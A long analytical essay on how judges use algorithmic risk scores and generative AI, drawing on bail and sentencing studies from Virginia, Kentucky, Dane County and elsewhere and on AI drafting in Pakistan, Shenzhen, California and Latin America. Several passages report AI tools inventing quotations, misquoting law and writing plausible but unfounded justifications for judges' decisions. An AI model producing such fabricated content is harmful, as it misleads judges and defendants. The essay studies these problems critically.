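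To measure reoffending, Ho compared defendants whose judges followed the advice with those whose judges rejected it, while Stevenson and Doleac compared whole groups of defendants before and after the tool was introduced. The second comparison is better evidence on whether a court should adopt a tool, because judges' choices about individual defendants can't distort it in the same way. Stevenson and Doleac's study has also been peer-reviewed. Ho's study was still a working paper in 2023, according to Tulane University's *Research Notes*, and its methods are harder to judge from the published summaries.

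### The score as a shield against blame

A judge may end up in the news for releasing someone who then commits a crime, but rarely for jailing someone harmless. Such coverage matters to judges' careers in Virginia, where the legislature decides every eight years whether to reappoint each judge. Concern about this could explain many of the refusals to divert offenders.

A low score might reduce the pressure, because the judge could point to it if something went wrong. The best evidence for this comes from a separate score for sex offenders, which Virginia introduced in 2001. High scores raised the top of the guideline range by 50, 100 or 300 percent and low scores left the range unchanged, so the tool was designed only to allow longer sentences. But according to the 2019 draft, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences fell by about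 24 percent.

Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they felt safer being lenient when they had a low risk score as a second opinion. The researchers named this the Willie Horton hypothesis, after an offender featured in political attack advertisements in the 1980s. Judges have some reason to fear a backlash against leniency. California voters recalled Judge Aaron Persky after he sentenced a Stanford student in 2016 to six months in jail for sexual assault.

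The alternative explanation, that judges learned from the score that these offenders were less dangerous than they had thought, is hard to believe because the score only ranked offenders against each other and gave no reoffending rates. But the shield explanation is still a hypothesis. In a later article, *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessment at Sentencing*, Stevenson and Doleac report that sentences for sexual assault, unlike those for rape, rose sharply. Virginia had changed how it calculated the guideline sentence for sexual assault at the same time, which may explain some of the difference.

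Evidence from bail in Kentucky fits the idea too. Judges there already saw risk predictions when the state added explicit recommendations, so Albright could isolate the effect of the recommendations, and found that they changed decisions by themselves. They may have done so by protecting judges from blame, since they added little information about the defendant. Even so, the 2018 brief by Stevenson and Doleac found that the median Kentucky judge released only 37 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, the recommended default.

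The protection from blame that a recommendation gives a judge can help or hurt a court that relies on her to catch errors. It can free her to be lenient when she already thinks leniency is right, but it also makes agreeing with a wrong score safer for her than correcting it, especially when the score is too high and the correction would mean releasing someone.

### Catalonia's very low override rate

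Agudo and colleagues cite a count in which Catalan prison officials disagree with RisCanvi's risk ratings 3.2 percent of the time. Virginia's judges refuse diversion far more often.

The two rates measure different things, because Catalan officials say whether they accept a rating, while Virginia judges decide on a punishment. A judge may agree that a thief is low-risk and still jail him because he stole from a charity. If someone had asked Virginia's judges only whether the score was right, they might have agreed much more often.

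The 96.8 percent agreement rate does not prove that the Catalan officials are rubber-stamping the ratings, since many prisoners' risk may be obviously low or high. If the official who confirms a rating also supplied the answers behind it, those answers may already reflect any disagreement. Determining whether officials review the ratings carefully would require looking at what they do when a rating is wrong.

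The override rate limits how many errors the officials can correct. They change 32 of every 1,000 ratings. If 150 were wrong, at least 118 would stay wrong, even if every change was an improvement. If only 30 were wrong, 32 changes could be close to perfect oversight. Risk scores usually make far more mistakes than that, so most errors probably go uncorrected, although many were impossible to recognise at the time.

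## Whether judges' overrides improve decisions: evidence from bail

An override improves a decision only when the judge is right and the tool is wrong. Virginia's records show how often judges departed from a sentencing tool, but not how often they were right to do so. The best evidence on that comes from bail hearings, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the defendant until the case ends.

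### Why bail is easier to study

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The law there gives judges a single aim, which is to release most defendants while minimizing missed court dates and new arrests. By that standard, a judge who detains someone who would have come to court and not been rearrested has made a prediction error.

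A sentencing judge also weighs punishment, deterrence and mercy, so a researcher can't count every departure from a risk score as an error.

Evidence from bail can show how well judges predict and how they react to advice, but not whether a sentence was just. Bail judges also work under different conditions from sentencing judges. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, bail judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. A sentencing judge often has more time and a fuller file, so she may catch errors that a bail judge would miss.

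### What detained defendants would have done

Bail research still has to deal with selective labels, meaning that outcomes are observed only for defendants who are released. Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants and releases 80, of whom 12 (15 percent) miss court or face a new arrest. A tool would also have released 80, but it would have detained ten of the people she released and released ten she detained. Four of the ten it would have detained were among the 12, so the 70 people both would release account for the other eight.

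The judge detained the other ten, so we don't know how they would have behaved. If none of them would have misbehaved, the tool's rate is 8 in 80, or 10 percent, which is better than the judge's. If all of them would have, its rate is 22.5 percent, which is much worse. The judge may have detained them because of a threat described in the police report, so we can't assume they would have behaved like released defendants with the same scores.

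Random assignment helps because strict and lenient judges then see similar defendants. Suppose judges who release 70, 80 and 90 percent of defendants find misconduct among 12, 13 and 14 percent of those they release. Extending this trend suggests a misconduct rate of 15 percent if a judge released everyone. A researcher can repeat this for only the defendants whose scores fall below a cutoff, to estimate the misconduct rate if the tool had released all of them.

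The last step is to compare each judge with the tool at the same release rate, because a judge who simply prefers to release more people than the tool recommends hasn't made a mistake in prediction. If the tool could release 80 percent of defendants with an 11 percent misconduct rate, a judge who releases 80 percent with a 13 percent misconduct rate is choosing the wrong people to release.

### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

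Angelova and colleagues applied this method to 37,855 cases before 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release and 54 percent of recommendations to detain, or 18 percent overall.

About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done if it had released the same share of defendants. On average, their discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. The other 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm.

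An estimated 69 percent of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random, though this estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. The misconduct rate was 15.9 percent among defendants the judges released, compared with an estimated 14.7 percent if they had released everyone. These rates would mean that the judges detained safer defendants than they released, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

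The main result depends on extending the line correctly and on the judges pursuing the aim the law gives them, and Angelova and colleagues checked both. When they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best case for the rest, at least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, the share was 91 percent, so it is unlikely that the judges were accepting more missed court dates to prevent violence.

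Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjustment for statistical noise, so their results were not just luck. The better judges were hard to identify from the outside because they overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and had similar experience and politics. The only trait that clearly predicted performance was a past career in the police. Judges with that background were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

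A court therefore could not tell which of these judges to trust by counting their overrides. Banning overrides would prevent many bad decisions, but it would also stop some judges from improving on the tool's decisions.

### What the better judges paid attention to

Both groups used the recorded facts in much the same way. When Angelova and colleagues modeled each group's decisions using only those facts, the two models performed almost identically. The better judges did better than their own model and the others did worse than theirs, so the difference between the groups probably came from information the algorithm lacked.

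The report on each defendant contained some of this information. Weaker judges put too much weight on a missing telephone number, as they did on the aggravating circumstances and out-of-state addresses described earlier, although all three were weak predictors of risk. They put too little weight on a charge of violence against an adult, which predicted risk better.

Weaker judges were also about 10 percentage points more likely to set money bail, although the report did not include what a defendant could afford. A judge who guesses wrong about this may detain a harmless person who can't pay and release a dangerous one who can. Better judges more often imposed conditions for a specific problem, such as drug treatment or an order to stay away from the victim. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, and less to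 race.

The clearest example of noise was how weaker judges reacted to other people's crimes. After they heard a case in which a defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a homicide or another serious violent offence, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. Misconduct among those released hardly changed. Better judges showed no such reaction.

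These comparisons are only suggestive because they rest on a small number of better judges. They do fit the account of unrecorded facts and noise given at the start, since extra information helped only the judges who could tell which parts of it mattered. A sentencing court shouldn't expect better overrides just from giving its judges a longer file.

### The current charge

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained one model to predict defendants' behavior and another to predict judges' decisions. They found a similar weakness and concluded that judges respond to noise as if it were signal.

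The current charge seems to have misled judges most. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who summarise the study in a 2026 review, write that judges were too ready to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and too strict with low-risk people who faced a serious one. For example, a judge might release a man with a long record of missed court dates because his current charge was only shoplifting. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 percent at nearly the same rate as those with a risk of 48 percent.

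The same habit may be proper at sentencing, where the seriousness of the offence is a central reason for a longer sentence whether or not it predicts reoffending. The judge makes a mistake if she also treats seriousness as evidence of risk, because she may then refuse probation to someone who would have completed it safely.

In simulations, releasing defendants according to the algorithm's ranking cut crime by up to 24.7 percent with no change in detention, or cut detention by up to 41.9 percent with no rise in crime. "Crime" mostly meant failing to appear in court. The simulations assume that judges always follow the algorithm, so the figures are an upper limit on what its advice could achieve when judges are free to ignore it.

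Ashesh Rambachan, an economist at MIT, used New York City data to test whether judges make systematic mistakes about risk. Judges may have reasons to treat some defendants more leniently, for example because they are young, and the resulting decisions can look like errors. He therefore checked whether any reasonable set of preferences, combined with accurate predictions, could explain a judge's decisions. If none could, he counted the judge as making systematic mistakes.

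Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports that he analysed 758,027 decisions and found such mistakes among at least 32 percent of judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give at least 20 percent for the version published in 2024. The two accounts probably draw on different drafts. Both figures are minimums, because the test does not count a judge as mistaken if preferences could explain the judge's decisions. They are therefore compatible with the 90 percent in the mid-Atlantic city, which measured only whether judges did worse than the tool.

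Rambachan also found that replacing judges' decisions with an algorithm's improved outcomes where the judges made systematic mistakes. Whether replacing all their decisions was an improvement depended on how much weight one gave to avoiding detention compared with preventing misconduct.

### The Dane County trial

Unlike these studies, a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, compared the same court with and without a tool (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment for every case, but gave the judge a printout with the scores and a recommendation only when the case number ended in an even digit.

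In both halves, the judge also had a police officer's sworn statement describing the arrest, and sometimes heard from the defence about the defendant's job, family and ties to the area. The judge mainly chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases a defendant on a signed promise to return.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests, using interim data from about 40 percent of the cases enrolled:

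| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Signature bond where the tool recommended cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail where the tool recommended a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge and the tool agreed about 70 percent of the time when the judge had not seen the tool's recommendation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mistakenly report this figure as the rate at which judges followed the recommendation. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, so the agreement rate is as poor a measure of the tool's influence here as it was in Virginia.

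Ben-Michael and colleagues treated a decision as an error if the judge gave a signature bond to someone who then misbehaved, or required cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. Nobody can observe the second kind of error directly. But the two halves should contain equal shares of people who would behave well on a signature bond, so if a smaller share of one half received a signature bond and behaved well, the judge must have required cash from more such people in that half. This comparison gives the difference in errors between the halves, but not the total in either.

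They found no significant difference for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. The judge also did not reliably override the recommendations that needed overriding. Imai and colleagues found hints that the score made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men it rated as risky, which might widen an existing gap, but they call this evidence only suggestive.

### Judge against score

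The score recommended cash bail in 36 percent of cases, while the judge required it in about 25 percent. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that always following the score would have led to more unnecessary cash bail, especially for non-white arrestees, without clearly reducing wrongful releases. Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judge when they gave it the same facts.

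Whether this makes the score worse than the judge depends partly on how bad each error is. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly better if an unnecessary cash bail counts as at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For violent crime, the judge was better even if an unnecessary cash bail counts as only about a third as bad as the crime. Below those values the evidence was ambiguous, and the score was not clearly better at any value tested.

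The Dane County result need not contradict the finding that most judges do worse than an algorithm, because the two studies set the algorithm's cutoff differently. Angelova and colleagues moved it to match each judge's release rate, while Ben-Michael and colleagues left it where local officials had set it. If most arrestees would behave well, a tool that recommends cash bail more often than the judge does will usually recommend it for more people who would have behaved well, even if it ranks people better. The Dane County result is therefore a stronger reason to distrust the tool's recommendations than to distrust the ranking behind them.

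The judge may also have been unusually good. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, note that only one judge took part, so the results don't show how other judges would have done.

### What an average of zero can hide

Suppose a judge and a tool disagree in 300 of 1,000 cases, and each is right in half of them. The judge switches to the tool's answer in 60 of the 300, but she can't tell good advice from bad. She corrects 30 errors and makes 30 new ones, so she ends up with as many errors as she would have made without the tool.

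Her total number of errors was unchanged, even though she followed 30 wrong recommendations and refused 120 right ones. A judge who ignored every recommendation would have the same total, while one who always knew when to trust the tool would make 150 fewer errors. A trial that reports only the average effect can't distinguish the first two judges, although the first needs protection from bad advice and the second needs a reason to read it. Helping 30 defendants also doesn't make up for the harm to the 30 others.

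The Dane County figures do not rule out something like this. Imai and colleagues' published counts show that the judge gave signature bonds to 705 people in each half, so seeing the score affected which people got them more than how many did. Of these, 211 had new criminal activity in the half where the judge had not seen the score, compared with 202 in the half where the judge had seen it. That is about 1.7 percentage points fewer errors with the score, but a simple calculation puts the margin of error at about seven points in either direction.

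The judge's agreement with the recommendations rose by only 5.6 points. If the judge had switched only towards the recommendation, errors would have fallen by 5.6 points if every switch was right, or risen by 5.6 points if every switch was wrong. Either change would be within the margin of error. Ben-Michael and colleagues call their estimates relatively precise, and their method adjusts for defendants' characteristics, which should narrow the margin somewhat. But the interim data are much better at ruling out a large effect than at showing whether the judge accepted the right advice.

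### How a trial can change the judge

The trial's design may have affected how the judge used the score. The usual analysis assumes that showing the score in one case doesn't affect decisions in others. Raji and Liu doubt this holds when one judge sees the score in every second case. People like to be consistent, so she might ignore a score that is missing half the time. Or she might learn how the tool tends to score defendants and apply that to the cases without a score, which would make her decisions in the two groups more alike than they would otherwise be.

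Suppose a judge follows 20 percent of contrary recommendations when the tool covers almost none of her cases, and this share rises by 0.4 percentage points for each additional percent of her cases it covers. She would follow 40 percent of them in a trial covering half her cases and 60 percent if the court adopted the tool for all cases. If the tool recommends a harsher decision than her own in 30 of every 100 cases it covers, and never a more lenient one, it would make 12 decisions per 100 harsher in the trial and 18 per 100 under full adoption.

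The bias can also go the other way. A judge might tire of high-risk warnings and respond to fewer of them as they become more common. A trial that shows her only half of them would then overstate the effect of full adoption. Raji and Liu also consider a judge who loses trust in the tool after seeing it make mistakes.

Imai and colleagues looked for effects of one case on the next and found none. But their test reshuffled which cases came with a score while keeping the share of such cases at half, so it couldn't detect an effect of the share itself. Raji and Liu suggest randomising judges as well as cases, so that some judges always see the score and others never do. This would need many judges, because a difference between only two could be due to temperament.

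The evidence comes from simulations that assume judges behave in these ways. In the most extreme case, for non-white women, changing the design altered the estimated effect by up to a factor of ten. This shows how much the design could matter if the assumptions hold, but nobody has shown that the Dane County judge behaved this way.

### Advice that changes incentives

Judges may also follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In Albright's Kentucky study, the recommendations changed bail decisions even though the predictions stayed the same, as McKay points out in *Who decides?* (2025).

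Protection from blame could have this effect, as a simple example shows. Suppose a judge thinks that releasing someone who commits a new crime is nine times as bad for her as detaining someone needlessly. She will release only defendants whose risk of a new crime is below 10 percent. If a recommendation to release takes some of the blame, so that a new crime is only four times as bad for her, she will release anyone whose risk is below 20 percent. She will now release a defendant with a 15 percent risk because of the recommendation, although she has learned nothing new about him.

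Electoral pressure can also favour detention. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed. Public scrutiny made these judges agree with the tool more often without noticeably improving their decisions, so a sentencing court can't assume that accountability will make judges check recommendations carefully.

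### Do judges rely on the tools too much?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence "does not suggest over-reliance". They base this on frequent overrides, the null result in Dane County and the fading influence of Virginia's sentencing tool, though they ask for longer studies.

The bail evidence supports them on the main point. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city would have made more accurate decisions if they had followed the algorithm more often. They typically erred by rejecting sound advice, so a reform that only encouraged more overrides would probably have made their decisions worse.

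But over-reliance means following wrong advice, and none of the three findings measures how often judges did that. A judge can override half of all recommendations and still accept most of the wrong ones. Judges in Dane County could have followed some wrong advice and refused some right advice and still produced the same average, as in the example of the 300 disagreements. Virginia's fading effect shows that judges paid less attention to one tool over time, but not which of its recommendations they stopped following.

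Some evidence also suggests that the recommendation itself influences judges, apart from the risk score behind it. In the mid-Atlantic city, release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detain, although misconduct rose only gradually with the score. The better judges, who were otherwise good at spotting the tool's mistakes, reacted to the switch almost exactly as the others did. A defendant one point above the cutoff could therefore be detained because of where officials had drawn the line.

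## Judges who use generative AI to research and draft

Many of the safeguards described so far, such as Wisconsin's requirement that judges give reasons other than the COMPAS score, depend on the judge explaining her sentence herself. A judge who receives a risk score or a proposed prison term still has to write that explanation. Generative AI can write it for her, and then the written reasons no longer show that she thought the case through.

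### What written reasons can prove

Suppose the judge in the burglary case decides on 18 months in prison and asks an AI assistant to draft the judgment. The draft mentions the defendant's guilty plea and his four months of drug treatment, and concludes that his two earlier thefts outweigh them. To write that paragraph herself, she would have had to notice the treatment and decide how much it mattered. She may have done neither, because the software found the treatment in the clinic's letter and put it where such judgments usually discuss mitigating facts. An appeal court can't tell from the judgment whether she considered the treatment herself.

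Written reasons have never fully proved that a judge thought a case through, because judges can justify a hunch afterwards and many sign drafts written by law clerks. But a clerk has usually read the file, and the judge can ask her why a fact is missing from the draft. A chatbot will also answer that question, but it may make up a plausible justification.

Software can also write reasons before anyone has thought about the case. For *ShiZhi*, Hou and Zeng (2025) trained a small language model on a collection of over 110,000 Chinese criminal cases to write the reasoning section of a judgment from only a description of the facts. The model picked the right charge about 86 percent of the time, and presumably wrote equally fluent reasons when it picked the wrong one.

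If the judge consults the software in private, the defence can't correct any mistakes. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a law paper on contract disputes, compares a judge who runs a contract through a model in chambers to one who commissions an expert report that no party can cross-examine. It proposes that the judge tell the parties beforehand which model, prompt and settings she will use, or leave the task to a neutral expert. At sentencing, this notice would let a defence lawyer point out, for example, that the prompt left out the defendant's drug treatment.

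### The Pakistan experiment

One large experiment followed judges who used an AI assistant, JudgeGPT, in their daily work. Mehmood and colleagues randomly assigned 1,559 judges from 118 Pakistani trial courts to three groups. The largest group, with 1,197 judges, got JudgeGPT and a course of six 90-minute lectures and practical exercises on how to use it, including which tasks suited the tool and how to check its answers against the sources. A second group of 180 got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and a control group of 182 got only the general course.

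The targeted course led judges to use the tool much more. After 40 weeks, judges who had taken it had sent over 200 prompts on average, about four times as many as those who had JudgeGPT and the general course.

Pakistan publishes the number of resolved cases only by district, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by how many of their judges had received the tool and the targeted course in early 2024. In the median district, where about 20 percent of judges had received both, the courts resolved about 1,848 more cases per year, an increase of 6.3 percent.

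The effect is surprisingly large. If the trained fifth of the judges produced the whole increase, each of them resolved nearly a third more cases. For the average participant, who decided 115 cases a month and sent about 22 prompts, that would be about 36 extra cases a month. Judges may have reused one answer in many similar cases. But they had also volunteered for the experiment, so judges in districts with high participation may have been unusually keen on reform. Case resolutions in these districts had not been growing faster than elsewhere before 2024, which counts against that explanation. Still, I trust the direction of the effect more than its size.

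The judges did not report working longer hours, so if the gain is real, they spent less time on each case. They had been spending 16.2 hours a week on research and writing, or about 37 minutes per case. With a third more cases, that falls to about 28 minutes, which has to include checking what the software wrote.

JudgeGPT ran on GPT-4. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* argues that newer models would probably produce larger gains because they write better and fabricate less information. Judges would also have fewer mistakes to find, and as with simple cases, a judge who rarely finds mistakes may stop checking for them.

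### What the judges asked for

Mehmood and colleagues also sorted the judges' prompts by the role they gave the tool. Nearly 60 percent asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge seemed to have already reached a decision and wanted help writing or editing the text. In another fifth, the judge handed over part of the judging, for example by asking what the right decision was, or by requesting the reasoning or a whole order while giving little input.

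The targeted course shifted prompts towards improving and summarising text and away from open legal questions, where the tool was more likely to invent an answer. It also seems to have made judges more likely to decide first and then have the tool carry out the decision.

However, judges who took the course used the tool much more, so they may still have delegated more decisions in total. For example, if untrained judges delegate a decision in 20 percent of 50 prompts, and the course halves that share but raises the number of prompts to 200, trained judges delegate 20 times instead of 10. A court that trains its judges should therefore track both the number of cases in which they ask the tool to decide and the share of prompts that make this request.

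The logs also can't show what the judge did after the answer appeared. A judge may ask for the right decision and then reject the answer after an hour's thought, or ask only for a summary and read nothing else.

### Why appeals say little about errors

Greater use of JudgeGPT did not lead to more appeals. At about the median level of exposure, appeals fell by 0.15 per 1,000 resolved cases, which is less than 1 percent of the usual rate and could be due to chance. This makes it unlikely that the tool caused many obvious mistakes, but subtler ones could easily leave the appeal rate unchanged.

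To appeal, someone has to notice a possible error and have the money and patience to challenge it. Better-written reasons may also persuade a losing party that an appeal is hopeless. For example, a court might decide 1,000 cases, 50 of them wrongly, and the losing parties might appeal 5 of the wrong decisions and 15 of the right ones, 20 in total. With a generative AI tool, the court might make 60 wrong decisions, of which the parties appeal 6. If the more polished judgments discourage two of the 15 appeals against right decisions, the total falls to 19, although errors have risen by a fifth.

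The number of successful appeals would be more informative, but those figures may take several years to become available. The appeals in the study also stayed within the trial courts, where a different judge heard them.

Mehmood and colleagues also tested the quality of the writing by having a GPT model compare judgments that the same judge wrote before and after the experiment began. The model rated the later judgment higher in 59 percent of comparisons for judges with the tool and the targeted course, and in 42 percent for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's choices 71 percent of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other. The judgments probably became clearer, but this is weak evidence that the judges decided more cases correctly, because clear legal prose is what language models are best at producing.

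The experiment covered more than sentencing, since Pakistan's trial courts also hear disputes over land, contracts and families. None of the results concerns the length of prison terms, and a tool could save time across all these cases while making sentencing worse.

### Shenzhen's drafting system

Courts in Shenzhen, China, routinely use AI for drafting. They launched their system in June 2024 and had used it in over 600,000 cases two years later, according to the financial news outlet Yicai's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026). The system began with civil and commercial cases but now covers criminal ones too. After a pilot in 23 courts, China's Supreme People's Court plans to extend it nationwide.

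The software summarises the facts, identifies the disputed issues and suggests questions for the hearing, but its main function is to draft the reasoning. The judge first reaches a provisional decision, the software writes reasons for it, and the judge revises the draft. Liu Zhuang, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong who interviewed about twenty of the system's judges and developers, told Yicai that he expects this sequence to last at least ten years.

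Choosing a provisional sentence before seeing the software's proposal protects the judge from anchoring on that proposal. Her provisional decision may still depend on the software if she has read only its summary of the facts.

Once a judge has decided, the software drafts reasons to support her decision, whatever it is. Liu Zhuang calls the danger an "echo of bias". If a judge settles on three years because a burglar seemed arrogant, she might struggle to justify the sentence when she writes the reasons herself, and so reconsider. The software can quickly produce a respectable argument from the burglar's earlier thefts and the value of the stolen goods. The better the draft, the less likely she is to notice that her decision was weak. Liu Zhuang stresses that there is not yet enough evidence for this concern, and he considers the system's benefits much larger than its risks.

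He is also not very worried about invented sources. Chinese judgments do not cite earlier cases in their reasoning, so the software mainly has to find the right statute, which it does by searching a legal database. This reasoning may not hold in countries where judges rely on precedent.

Under China's rules, only the judge is responsible for the judgment, and she is accountable for the quality of her cases for life. This gives her a strong incentive to correct mistakes that somebody could later trace to her. The incentive is weaker when a sentence is six months too long but comes with good reasons, because nobody is likely to identify it as a mistake.

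Judges who handle small loan disputes told Liu Zhuang that they had little use for the system because these cases need no complicated reasoning. Restricting a drafting tool to simple cases would therefore remove much of its appeal to judges.

### Trials in England and California

The English and Californian projects are at an earlier stage:

| Courts | What the tool may do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
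| English Crown Court (planned) | Summarise case material, research the law, identify cases ready for trial | No role in judicial decisions; controlled tests before any use in court |
| Los Angeles County | Research, summarise motions, help draft tentative rulings | Civil cases so far, though the contract allows some criminal motions |
| Riverside County | Research and draft memos for judges | Mainly civil and probate cases; staff do not use it for tentative rulings |

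In June 2026, the UK government's press release *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims* announced AI assistants for legal professionals and staff in the Crown Court, which handles serious crime in England and Wales. New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence roll-out to tackle Crown Court delays* (2026) notes that developers had not yet built the assistants. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that officials see them as digital paralegals and promise that AI will play no part in judicial decisions.

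That promise is hard to keep if the tool summarises the evidence. A 300-page file might contain one page about the defendant caring for a disabled brother. If the summary leaves it out and the judge relies on the summary, the software has affected the sentence without recommending anything. The planned tests should therefore check the summaries for omissions as well as accuracy.

In California, both counties are testing a tool from Learned Hand that combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) reports that six Los Angeles judges and their research attorneys use it. They may use it to help draft a tentative ruling, a provisional decision that the judge can still change.

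A judge who starts from a tentative ruling sees the software's answer before she works out her own, which reverses the order used in Shenzhen. Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, fears that this could sway judges before they have done their own analysis, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026). Learned Hand's founder, Shlomo Klapper, replies that users can check the source of each point. Checking those sources helps a judge confirm what the draft contains, but it can't reveal an argument that the draft left out.

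Neither county uses the tool for sentencing. But the Los Angeles contract covers motions to exclude evidence and requests from convicted people for a new chance at freedom. It would also permit its use on claims that racial bias affected a conviction or sentence. One judge told CalMatters that colleagues had described how the tool could draft tentative decisions on such claims. Court officials deny any plans to do this.

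When Klapper asked Riverside's court which work caused the most trouble, court staff suggested criminal matters with the largest paper records, such as challenges to death sentences. Courts want drafting tools most for the longest files, where a missing fact is hardest to spot, even though they have restricted sentencing tools to simple cases for safety.

Defendants may never learn that a judge used the tool. Both counties' policies require disclosure only if AI wrote the entire document, so a judge who rewrites one paragraph apparently would not have to disclose its use. A Los Angeles spokesperson told CalMatters that the court tests the tool only on motions that judges have already decided, but the contract allows tests on live cases.

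### When the final check failed

Some judges have already issued AI-assisted text that nobody had properly checked. In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings after litigants pointed out errors, according to the ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. Both were civil cases. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* reports that the rulings misquoted state law, mentioned people unconnected to the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants.

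In Mississippi, a law clerk for Judge Henry Wingate used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft an order. Wingate told the Senate in a letter that his drafts normally go through several levels of review, but this one reached the public record without them. Route Fifty's *Federal judge in Mississippi admits staff used AI to draft inaccurate order* (2025) reports that he first called the order's errors "clerical" and admitted the use of AI only months later. In New Jersey, an intern for Judge Julien Neals did research with ChatGPT, although Neals banned AI for such work. Fox News' *Federal judges acknowledge court ruling errors* reports that he had given the rule only verbally.

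Each judge had a safeguard that would have worked if his staff had followed it. Neals has since put his ban in writing. Wingate now requires a second independent review and a printed copy of every case a draft cites. Printing the cases will expose invented ones, but the reviewer must still read the real ones closely enough to see whether they support the decision.

Nobody knows how often this happens. The federal courts' administrative office keeps no statistics on withdrawn opinions, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). The known cases probably overrepresent errors that outsiders can easily spot. For example, a litigant will notice a stranger's name in a ruling but won't notice that the judge let software decide how much weight to give a guilty plea.

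In a Colombian trial for sexual offences against a child, the defence found a draft conviction in the court's digital file before the trial had ended. The draft assessed the evidence, imposed 18 years in prison and showed signs of AI use, according to El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial*. Colombia's Supreme Court intervened to protect the defendant's rights to due process and an impartial trial. The draft would have been just as improper if a person had written it, since the closing arguments were still to come. But software makes it easy to produce a complete judgment that early, and the defence could not have recognised the problem if the same text had appeared a month after the trial.

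A judge in Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, convicted a man of robbery in June 2025 over a break-in at a flat and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. The defence appealed, mainly over the evidence. The appeal judges found that the judgment still contained a chatbot's message to the user that section IV was ready to copy and paste, with the citations removed. In that section, the judge had rejected the defence's objections to two central pieces of evidence, the security camera footage and an expert's comparison of it with the defendant.

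Neither side had complained about AI, but the appeal judges of the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel annulled the conviction on their own initiative in October 2025 and ordered a new trial. They conceded in *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025) that they would never have discovered the AI use without that line. They could not tell whether the judge had asked the chatbot to tidy up his own reasoning or to decide the point for him. Because the citations were gone, they also couldn't see what the reasoning was based on.

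In March 2026, the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, reversed the annulment in *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. The justices held that appeal courts should examine the reasons a judge gives, not how he arrived at them. His deliberations are secret, so he need not disclose what tools he used. The province's rules on AI bind judges, but breaking them does not by itself invalidate a judgment. The justices sent the case back to a new panel in Esquel to decide the original appeal.

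A good argument for this ruling is that, if the reasons are sound and the defendant can challenge them, a new trial puts the victims through the case again without necessarily making the outcome more accurate. But the appeal judges can then examine only the text, which software can write well whether or not the judge has thought about the case. A judge who used the chatbot to improve his wording could produce the same text as one who let it decide, and under this ruling the defence can't demand the prompt that would show which happened.

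## What the law requires of human review

In Chubut, breaking the rules on AI does not by itself invalidate a judgment, so the province needs some other way to enforce them. Rules elsewhere have a similar gap in enforcement. A law on human review can require that a person make the decision, that the person be able to check the software's advice, or that someone verify that the person checks it. Most rules for courts clearly require only the first, perhaps because a signature is enough to prove it.

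### Rules that a person must decide

A 2025 Virginia law requires a judge or another responsible official to make every decision on bail, sentencing or parole, even if an AI tool has made a recommendation. The defence can raise any objection to the recommendation that existing law allows, but the statute adds no right to inspect the tool. A judge who approves a recommendation in ten seconds still complies with the statute. The statute may not cover Virginia's own risk score, since an official can calculate it by hand on a worksheet.

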